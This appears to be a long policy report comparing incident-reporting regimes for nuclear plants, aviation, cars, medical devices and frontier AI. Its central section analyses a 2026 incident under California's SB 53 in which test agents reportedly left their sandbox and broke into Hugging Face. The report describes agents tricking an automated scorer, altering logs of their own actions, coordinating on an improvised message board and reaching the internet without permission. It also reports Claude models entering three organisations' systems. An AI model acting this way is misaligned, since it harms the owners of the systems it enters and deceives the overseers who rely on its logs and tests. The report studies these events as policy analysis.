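Such close supervision is possible because the country has fewer than 100 power reactors, all in fixed places, and none can run without a licence. But a few inspectors can't watch every valve, and much of what they read comes from the plant's own records, so they aren't as independent of the company as capture-recapture requires.

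A separate rule requires plants to report defects in parts that could create a substantial safety hazard. In March 2011, an audit by the NRC's inspector general found that companies running more than a quarter of the plants weren't reporting such defects properly. The NRC's own guidance was contradictory, and some companies had taken it to mean that they needed to report a defect only if it had led to a reportable event. The audit doesn't show what share of defects went unreported, but it suggests that the industry, much like Boeing with its broken alert, reported events more reliably than faults that hadn't yet caused one.

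The worst known failure happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001 the NRC wanted reactors of its type to check for cracks around the tubes that pass through the reactor's lid. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to let the plant keep running until February 2002, partly by describing its earlier inspections as more thorough than they had been. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The company later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million.

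The plant had resident inspectors throughout. The damage was on top of the reactor, which was hard to inspect while it was running, but there were other signs, including acid deposits and filters that kept clogging with rust. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in 2004 that NRC staff had known about several of these signs but hadn't recognised how serious they were.

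## OpenAI, Hugging Face and California's incident-reporting law, 2026

During an internal test in July 2026, AI models built by OpenAI left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. As at Davis-Besse, staff had seen signs of trouble beforehand without recognising how serious they were. Unlike OpenAI, the nuclear plant had government inspectors on site. It also had a legal duty to report, whereas a California official later said that the state's new law on AI incidents hadn't required a report from OpenAI. Almost everything the public knows about the break-in comes from documents that companies chose to publish.

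### Who disclosed what

Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and login credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

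OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company. On 20 July its security staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two cases were probably connected, and it told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

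That was fast, but one sentence in the statement could easily mislead. After describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader would probably conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the alert concerned what the models were doing to OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the two. The company had called its findings preliminary and credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's side, so the sentence may only have been loosely drafted.

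These were the main disclosures that summer:

| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | What it added | Who else could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's notice | An AI system had broken in. | Law enforcement and outside specialists, using Hugging Face's records |
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | The models were OpenAI's. | Hugging Face, for events on its own systems |
| Late July | Hugging Face's full account and two OpenAI updates | The models had also used accounts on four other services. | Hugging Face and the other services |
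| 30 July | Anthropic's statement | Its models had entered three organisations' systems. | The three organisations, once they knew |
| By 10 August | Meta's statement | Its models had also broken into real systems. | Whoever owned the systems |
| 10 August | State hearing | An official said the law hadn't required a report. | Anyone who read the law |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June. | A security firm that OpenAI had hired |
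| 26 August | Outside investigators' report | What the models did between 7 and 13 July, and why | OpenAI, which held the transcripts |

OpenAI's first statement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. A company representative told legislators that Anthropic had gone through about 141,000 test logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. People outside Anthropic probably would not have reported these cases.

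According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute was running the test, so it didn't have to rely on Anthropic to learn of the incident.

Other developers disclosed nothing comparable at first. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that their silence didn't mean they had no incidents. As in Dye's model, outsiders couldn't tell a company that was hiding an incident from one that had none to disclose.

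### The warnings in May and June

The most damaging passages in OpenAI's 37-page technical report concern the weeks before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

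On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI therefore couldn't have given a regulator a complete account on 5 July, even if a rule had required one, without first asking the other teams what they knew. Similarly, a paralegal at Cruise wrote the crash report without the facts that dozens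 of colleagues had.

OpenAI's staff had already made some of this public on 5 August, when they described the agents' May activity at Black Hat, a security conference. But the technical report gave the fullest account of what employees had noticed and when, and outsiders had little means of checking it.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, study the incident. The two organisations sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and published a 91-page report.

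Investigators from METR and Redwood corrected an important part of OpenAI's first account. In July the company had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's answers. The investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers, and OpenAI's August account likewise says that most agents already had them. METR and Redwood told *Fortune* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers it might otherwise reject as cheating. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

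The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes as the period OpenAI defined as in scope. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. The terms of their investigation excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did, but not why staff had let the tests continue after the June alert. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised their report but told Mission Local that it barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

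OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, according to Redwood Research. The investigators had some protection because their report opens with a statement of whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication.

These terms are better than the ones Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel in one respect, because OpenAI wasn't a paying client. They are much weaker than those of the NTSB, which decides for itself what to examine after an air accident. CrowdStrike, the security firm that checked some of OpenAI's main findings, was helping the company's lawyers.

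Both August reports left gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how far the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI didn't respond when she asked about this. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from the company's systems.

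### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the provisions below are in the statute's reporting section, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, and the penalties are in a separate section.

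| Part of the rule | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| Content | The date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
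| Updates | Optional |
| Review | The office must review developers' reports. It may review reports from the public. |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only if the attorney general sues |
| Publication | None for individual reports, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. Anonymised annual summaries begin in 2027. |

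The reporting section doesn't require a developer to preserve its logs or hand them over. A company could meet the content requirement with a few sentences, whereas NHTSA's crash form requires far more information, even about a crash that causes only minor damage.

The trigger has four categories:

| Category of critical safety incident | Did the July incident fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changing or stealing them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody reported an injury. |
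| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No. The known damage was far smaller. |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt. |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

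The deception category also excludes deception in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a July analysis of the conditions by two lawyers, concluded that the law arguably didn't require a report. Much of their uncertainty came from facts that OpenAI hadn't yet published.

### Testing the deception category

Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August investigation largely settled that question. It found that agents had tried to alter logs of their own actions and trick a scorer, which are deceptive techniques in any ordinary sense of the words. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that a test scorer isn't one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", but that argument is weaker for the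 logs.

KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion for tests more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI's test measured how well models could hack a set of practice targets, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. If it covered every evaluation, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened before a model's release, which would make little sense in a law that requires incident reports to include whether the incident involved internal use.

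The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. The incident did limited financial harm and no physical harm, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its public products use. In a later test, it found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

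There is a good case on the other side. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the catastrophic risks listed in SB 53 include serious cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own and models that evade human control. The July incident was a smaller example of both. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world and wrote that there was no earlier known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. The company would therefore find it awkward to argue that the incident showed no material increase in risk.

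After the August reports, the incident looks closer to reportable than it did in July. A cautious developer would have filed a report, since it is short and confidential. But the law lets the developer judge first whether an incident is reportable, and in this case the answer depends on what counts as deception and how much a single event changes the odds of a disaster. Arnold and Llerena object that companies often can't answer those questions without an investigation, while a report is meant to help officials decide whether to investigate.

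### The hearing on 10 August

Two committees of the California Assembly had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the news broke. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, didn't say whether it had, but replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

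Snow also acknowledged that the state had learned of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure. His office had since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53. Seven months after the law took effect, it was still writing procedures for handling serious reports.

He didn't explain which condition the incident had failed to meet. The California Assembly committees' background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the law as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that might have applied. Bauer-Kahan likewise talked about 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Snow's office may have analysed the deception category privately, but the public discussion didn't cover it.

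OpenAI's representative told the committees that he couldn't give a legal classification until the company finished its investigation, and offered to follow up. The state had announced its conclusion 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on the warnings and the log tampering. In September the office was still defending the law's scope.

SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report incidents with less powerful models, though it encourages them to. Anthropic's representative said that one of the company's three incidents involved a model that wasn't a frontier model, so Anthropic could have chosen not to report it even if the incident had met every other condition.

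### What a report would have added

OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the July incident had qualified, the company's report would have been due by 4 August. By then OpenAI had published more than the law requires. It wouldn't have had to update the report when it learned more about the warnings in May and June. The public couldn't have obtained the report and would have had to wait for an anonymised summary in 2027.

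The office could have passed the report to the governor, legislators, other state agencies or the federal government. That would have helped officials if OpenAI had said nothing publicly. But Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would have produced.

Requiring a report at an earlier stage would have made more difference than requiring a longer one. If the law had covered agents reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to report the late-May sighting by about 10 June. If it had covered the activity behind the 27 June alert, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face. Neither report would necessarily have stopped the attack, because the state office could only have asked questions, not halted a test. But a question about the late-May sighting might have led OpenAI's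 teams to share their findings with each other before July.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same terms as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena. Developers therefore don't have to apply three different tests, but an incident that doesn't meet the shared definition isn't covered in any of the three states.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The shorter deadline would have changed little in this case, since OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that limit how officials can share what companies tell them about the risks of using models internally. They give the example of information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" when federal security officials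 might need it.

### The case for a narrow trigger

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That aim is reasonable, because AI companies have ordinary break-ins and outages like everyone else, and models often cheat and probe their surroundings during tests. OpenAI reviewed millions of test and training runs after the incident. A rule covering every attempt to get around a control could overwhelm the state office with trivial reports, as repetitive device reports once overwhelmed the FDA's reviewers.

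Early reporting can also take staff away from containing an incident, and a detailed report may describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest that companies file a simple notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the problem. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the companies that look hardest for problems don't suffer for it.

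But this defence doesn't justify where the law now draws the line. In the July incident, unlike an ordinary break-in, the company's own product was the intruder. Serious cases like this also seem rare enough that an office could read the reports. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. There are surely others METR doesn't know about. Even so, requiring reports only when a model enters someone else's systems without permission would produce far fewer of them than requiring reports of every attempt to cheat, and it would have covered the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

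Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or reveal a failure of safety or security. They argue that a law that requires so little information can cover a broad range of events, and that lawmakers should reserve narrow criteria for more demanding disclosures.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Besides incident reports, the law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Those summaries could reveal a problem that does not meet the law's definition of an incident, but only if the developer has noticed it and thinks it matters.

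### Senator Wiener's two bills

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but didn't think the work was finished. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the 2025 bill, SB 53, was itself weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

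By September, Wiener had told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, with no need to prove deception or injury. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about risk. The bill's audits might have mattered more, because an auditor could have asked about the May sightings without waiting for a reportable incident.

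### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, five days before its technical report, its global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law. The team wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

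Mandatory monitoring would address a weakness in incident reporting, since developers can't report what they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took a week to learn what its models had done to Hugging Face. But as Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the request, it concentrates on what companies must watch for and secure. It wouldn't by itself give the state the logs or let an outside investigator choose which months to examine. In the May and June episodes, the failure came after OpenAI's people had seen the warning signs.

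The request may also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could become a "moat" because smaller developers would find them harder to afford. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state rules. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary. SB 53 already imposes some duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and legislators could do the same with monitoring.

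On 10 November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do. Proposed federal legislation and the EU's rules take other approaches.

### Did voluntary disclosure work?

OpenAI can fairly claim to have been forthcoming about the incident. It told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it found it and told the public a day later, though no authority had ordered it to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. OpenAI then published an account that embarrassed it and gave outsiders access to its models' reasoning. Its disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents that at least two of the affected organisations had missed. A company might have disclosed less if it expected to be punished for every admission.

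The less flattering explanation is that the public learned of the incident because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI knew its models were involved. Once OpenAI found the matching credentials, Hugging Face also knew of their involvement, and OpenAI could no longer realistically keep it secret.

OpenAI might have discovered the attack without Hugging Face's notice. Its own alert on 19 July led its staff to the stolen credentials, and they would probably have contacted Hugging Face about them anyway. No one can know whether either company would then have told the public.

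The earlier episodes are better evidence because no outside victim had announced them. OpenAI reported a software flaw to its supplier on 6 July but didn't publicly describe the agents' May activity until August. In early September, according to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to another May incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. But the company did announce an escape by another model on 20 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, and Anthropic disclosed incidents that the victims hadn't noticed.

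Voluntary disclosure therefore revealed much more than SB 53 would have, but it began with a victim that was able to detect the intrusion. Hugging Face employs security specialists and was using AI to search its logs for intruders. A small business with the same intruder might have found nothing, as happened at two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases.

State attorneys general may still obtain information that the outside investigators couldn't. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A subpoena can require OpenAI to hand over the internal messages from May and June, which would show who knew about the agents' behaviour and why the tests continued.

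## Which regimes came closest to complete records

California's attorney general can demand the messages OpenAI's staff sent in May and June, but those messages won't show how many incidents other AI developers did not report. The regulators of cars, medical devices and nuclear plants can't give that figure for their own industries either. In the table below, "unknown" means no reliable measurement exists.

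| Regime | Coverage | Content completeness | Timeliness | Who holds the evidence | Independent channel | Audit | How known gaps came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash order | Unknown; probably low for some Level 2 carmakers | Unknown; Cruise left out the dragging | Unknown overall; Tesla filed 123 reports months late | Company | Police, news, lawsuits | No routine verification; one audit of Tesla | NHTSA watched Cruise's video and compared Tesla's dates; the NTSB contacted Ford |
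| California driving reports | Unknown | Varied with each company's definitions | Unknown | Company | Police and bystanders for collisions; none for most disengagements | Unknown | Outsiders compared companies' definitions and totals |
| Medical devices | Unknown; surveys suggest it is low | Often thin; the maker had examined the device in 37% of cases | 71–86% on time | Hospital and manufacturer | Hospitals, patients, lawsuits | FDA inspections | Surgeons, journalists, researchers |
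| Airline accidents | Nearly complete, but unmeasured | High for the flight itself; lower for factory records | Usually immediate, but unmeasured | NTSB, once it takes custody | Controllers, airports, passengers | NTSB investigation | Laboratory tests, recorders, badge records |
| Voluntary aviation reports | Unknown | Memories that NASA doesn't verify | Unknown | NASA has the accounts; airlines have the flight data | Radar and recorders, but anonymity hampers matching | None for individual reports | Comparison with flight recorders |
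| Nuclear events | Unknown; weaker for defects | Detailed form; accuracy unknown | Unknown | Plant, with free access for inspectors | Resident inspectors | NRC inspections; a 2011 audit | The audit; workers at Davis-Besse |
| State frontier-AI law | Unknown | Unknown; the law asks for a short statement | Unknown | Developer | Victims, outside testers | State review, without a right to the logs | Hugging Face; developers' own disclosures |

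Airline accidents come closest to a complete record. Even there, the coverage entry is a judgement, but a safe one, because people outside the airline would almost certainly notice a crash. Timeliness is best measured for medical devices, where it is poor. Researchers could measure it because the FDA publishes the dates, so a regime that publishes less may look better only because nobody can calculate its delays.

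### Four explanations for better records

Fear of penalties may explain why some companies report more fully, but it doesn't always prevent them from giving false information. By the time Cruise signed its consent order with NHTSA, it had reviewed its old crash reports and added missing details to four of them. At Davis-Besse, employees gave the NRC false information even though it had the power to shut the plant. They had a reason to lie, because an honest answer might have closed the plant at once and they risked a penalty for a false one only if somebody found out.

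NASA receives more than 10,000 reports a month, many from pilots describing their own mistakes, because people who report get protection. But NASA's system gives no protection for accidents, which have the most complete records. Protection seems to matter most when nobody else saw what happened.

Independent custody of the evidence mainly improves the content of records. Alaska Airlines couldn't choose which parts of the door-plug flight to leave out of the flight data recorder. But an agency can still lose evidence it already holds, as the FAA did in the 1980s. After the government fired three-quarters of air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA often cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. According to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, a sceptical consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the raw reports from three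 of the agency's nine regions. Many of those reports had never entered the national database.

The FAA raised its count of pilot reports from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. Its database had held only 60 percent of the reports for the first year and 51 percent for the second, so a 24 percent rise between the two years had looked like 5 percent. Pilots had filed the reports, but staff entered them only after an investigation, and some reports were never investigated or never reached headquarters. From January 1985, staff had to log every report on arrival.

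Independent channels do most for coverage, as Hugging Face did by noticing the break-in, but only where the outsider can see the harm.

Independent channels and custody fit the table best of the four explanations. The agency learns of an incident from an outside witness and can work out what happened from evidence the company can't edit. Protection partly substitutes for a witness where there is none. Penalties depend on the other three, because an agency can't punish an omission it doesn't know about.

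Auditors can sometimes measure omissions directly. Whistleblowers alleged that managers at the Dallas-Fort Worth air traffic control facility were deliberately misclassifying controllers' errors. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) describes 62 incidents that managers there had wrongly blamed on pilots or recorded as non-events. The auditors then checked 372 incidents at other facilities against records such as radar and voice data, and found three misclassified. From the randomly sampled incidents, they estimated that between one and seven of the 484 errors attributed to pilots outside Dallas that year were actually controllers' errors.

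No regime in the table has a measurement as good as the auditors', but theirs covers only incidents that somebody had already recorded. Facilities near airports relied on controllers to report their own errors, and the auditors couldn't reclassify errors that nobody had reported.

### Does punishment make people hide incidents?

In aviation, a "just culture" is a system that spares people who make honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and deliberate violations. The argument for it is that a pilot or controller may be the only person who knows about a near miss. If they could lose their licence for reporting it, they may say nothing, and the next crew will face the same hazard, such as a misleading chart. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, objected that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another."

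Reports fall when protection disappears. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA gave immunity to airlines that reported their near misses, and it received an average of 1,620 reports a year, according to McKenzie and Shughart in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*. In 1972, when the immunity expired, it received 231. Near misses themselves can hardly have fallen by 86 percent in a year. But fear of punishment may not fully explain the drop in reports. Eisenbraun (1980) notes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that many people in aviation also believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they had given it.

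Trust in whoever receives the reports may matter as much as immunity. In 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme, which offered to waive discipline, but aviation groups opposed it and it had little success. The next year NASA took over the reports, and their number rose about tenfold.

A prosecution can also reduce reporting even if nobody goes to prison. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw another plane being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but imposed no punishment. Moxon reported in *Flight International* that controllers' incident reports then fell by half. The figure comes from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which was campaigning for legal protection at the time.

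Reports to Denmark's aviation regulator fell because a freedom-of-information law forced it to reveal their contents in 1997. It received half as many in 1998 as in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration Denmark (2007). In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, banned officials from disclosing the reports and barred prosecutions based on them. Airline and other flight reports rose by more than 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

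Supporters of just culture often cite Denmark, where reports rose 75 percent after a new law. The law changed three things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from its ban on prosecutions. If reports were still at their 1998 level when the law took effect, the rise brought them back to only 88 percent of their 1996 level. The new system did give the regulator hundreds of air traffic reports a year of a kind it hadn't received before.

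The most informative American figures come from a period when controllers gained a confidential, non-punitive way to report errors. Recorded controller errors rose from 1,234 in the 2009 financial year to 1,887 in 2010, which the FAA attributed mostly to better reporting. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) checks this explanation against figures from the centres that handle high-altitude flights. Those centres had detected errors automatically for years, so a change in controllers' willingness to report should have affected their figures less. Recorded errors there still rose by 39 percent, from 353 to 489.

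If real errors rose at the same rate everywhere else, that would account for 475 of the 653 additional errors. Another 147 were landings in southern California that officials reclassified as errors after withdrawing a waiver, which would leave only about 30 that better reporting could explain. The rate elsewhere may have been different, since controllers near airports do a different job, but the FAA clearly attributed too much of the increase to better reporting.

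Yet the non-punitive programme produced new information. About half of the controllers' confidential reports described events that weren't in the FAA's official database. Not all of these events were errors that belonged there, but managers would not otherwise have known about them. So the people who read confidential reports can learn a lot from protected reporting even when it barely changes the public count.

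Automatic detection had a larger effect on the count. Bellamy (2013) reported that recorded cases of planes flying too close together reached 4,394 in 2012, and that the FAA attributed this number to a system that recorded cases without waiting for a pilot or controller to report them. The previous year's figure was 1,895. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* adds that government auditors doubted whether changes in reporting could explain the whole increase.

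### What protection costs

Bond objected that NASA's promise of immunity let rule-breakers escape punishment. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but immunity blocked another 116. One airline gave its pilots blank NASA forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. At that time, a single report protected everyone involved in the incident, including those who hadn't filed one.

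Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, thought the agency was blaming immunity for its own delays. About 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA in time whether a report existed. He attributed another 40 percent to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

Bond wanted to abolish the immunity but settled for narrowing it in 1979. From then on, it protected only the person who reported, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation even if it couldn't impose a penalty. Pilots' groups had warned that weakening the immunity would ruin the system. NASA was receiving about 5,000 reports a year then and receives far more now. Much else has changed since, but the narrower immunity has clearly been enough to keep people reporting.

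The evidence therefore supports protecting people who report their own mistakes, but it gives little reason to protect colleagues who stay silent and none to let a safety report shield an individual's misconduct. Auditors later warned that the controllers' programme could come to look like an "amnesty program", partly because it had accepted reports about conduct rather than performance, according to AVweb's *ATC Safety Program Not Working*.

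### Protecting a person and excusing a company

Nothing in the Danish or Dutch figures suggests that companies disclose more if regulators forgive them for concealing information. A pilot who misreads a chart may be the only person who can report the mistake, while a company that withholds a video has the evidence, a legal duty to report and a financial reason not to. At Dallas, managers misclassified the errors to reduce the number recorded at their facility, so immunity for controllers who admitted their errors wouldn't have stopped the managers.

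A regulator can encourage companies to report incidents by reducing penalties for those that report promptly, but leniency toward concealment has the opposite effect. Suppose concealment is discovered one time in ten, and the company is then fined $1.5 million, the amount NHTSA fined Cruise. The expected cost of hiding an incident is $150,000. A company that cares only about money will report if reporting costs less than that, but it can cost much more if it grounds a fleet. Better ways to learn about incidents from outside the company raise the chance of discovery and make every fine more effective.

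Many US states encouraged companies to look for their own environmental violations by keeping the results of internal audits out of court or by waiving some penalties. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that limited immunity from penalties tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it because firms had less reason to prevent violations.

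Firms that come forward may also deserve lighter supervision afterwards. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. Regulators had meanwhile shifted their attention to other firms. Disclosure may not have caused the improvement, because better-run companies may be more willing to disclose. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* reports related research in which regulators' surveillance mattered more than their threats to whether firms kept such promises.

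For a case like Cruise's, this suggests protecting the paralegal who wrote the incomplete report and any engineer who pointed out the omission. The company could have qualified for a smaller fine by correcting the report the next day, but not after a month of silence.

### The incentive not to look

A company can also underreport incidents without concealing any. If carmakers have to report only the crashes they learn of, one that notices few of its crashes can comply fully and still look safer than a rival that monitors its cars more closely.

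Ford's crash reporting can depend heavily on somebody contacting the company. The NTSB found that 16 of Ford's 35 Level 2 crash reports up to December 2025 came from drivers or their representatives. Only two were listed as coming from the cars' own data, and in one of those the driver had told Ford about the crash. Ford filed 17 of the reports in the order's first 35 months, and 18 in the 19 months after it had reported the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. The monthly rate almost doubled, perhaps because Ford was searching harder or because more people were using BlueCruise. Under the order, Ford had nothing to gain from improving its data programmes, though there is no evidence that it designed them to avoid learning about crashes.

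One remedy is to start the reporting deadline when a company could reasonably have known of a crash. Consumer Reports' proposed duty to look for crashes comes close to this, but a carmaker could get around it by building cars that send less data. The NTSB's proposal for automatic crash notification would prevent this. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) also calls for cars to record whether the system was on, what warnings it gave and which faults it had. Without those records, a carmaker could learn of a crash promptly and still not know whether it was reportable.

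Regulators can also require a report whenever a machine raises an alarm. The NTSB did this for certain alerts from the equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another plane. It received about 950 reports in the first year. A retired controller sorted them first, and 260 seemed worth a closer look, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. That number of reports is manageable, and nobody has to decide whether an event was serious before reporting it. But the rule misses events if the alarm fails, and a company that sets its own alarm's threshold could raise it to avoid reporting.

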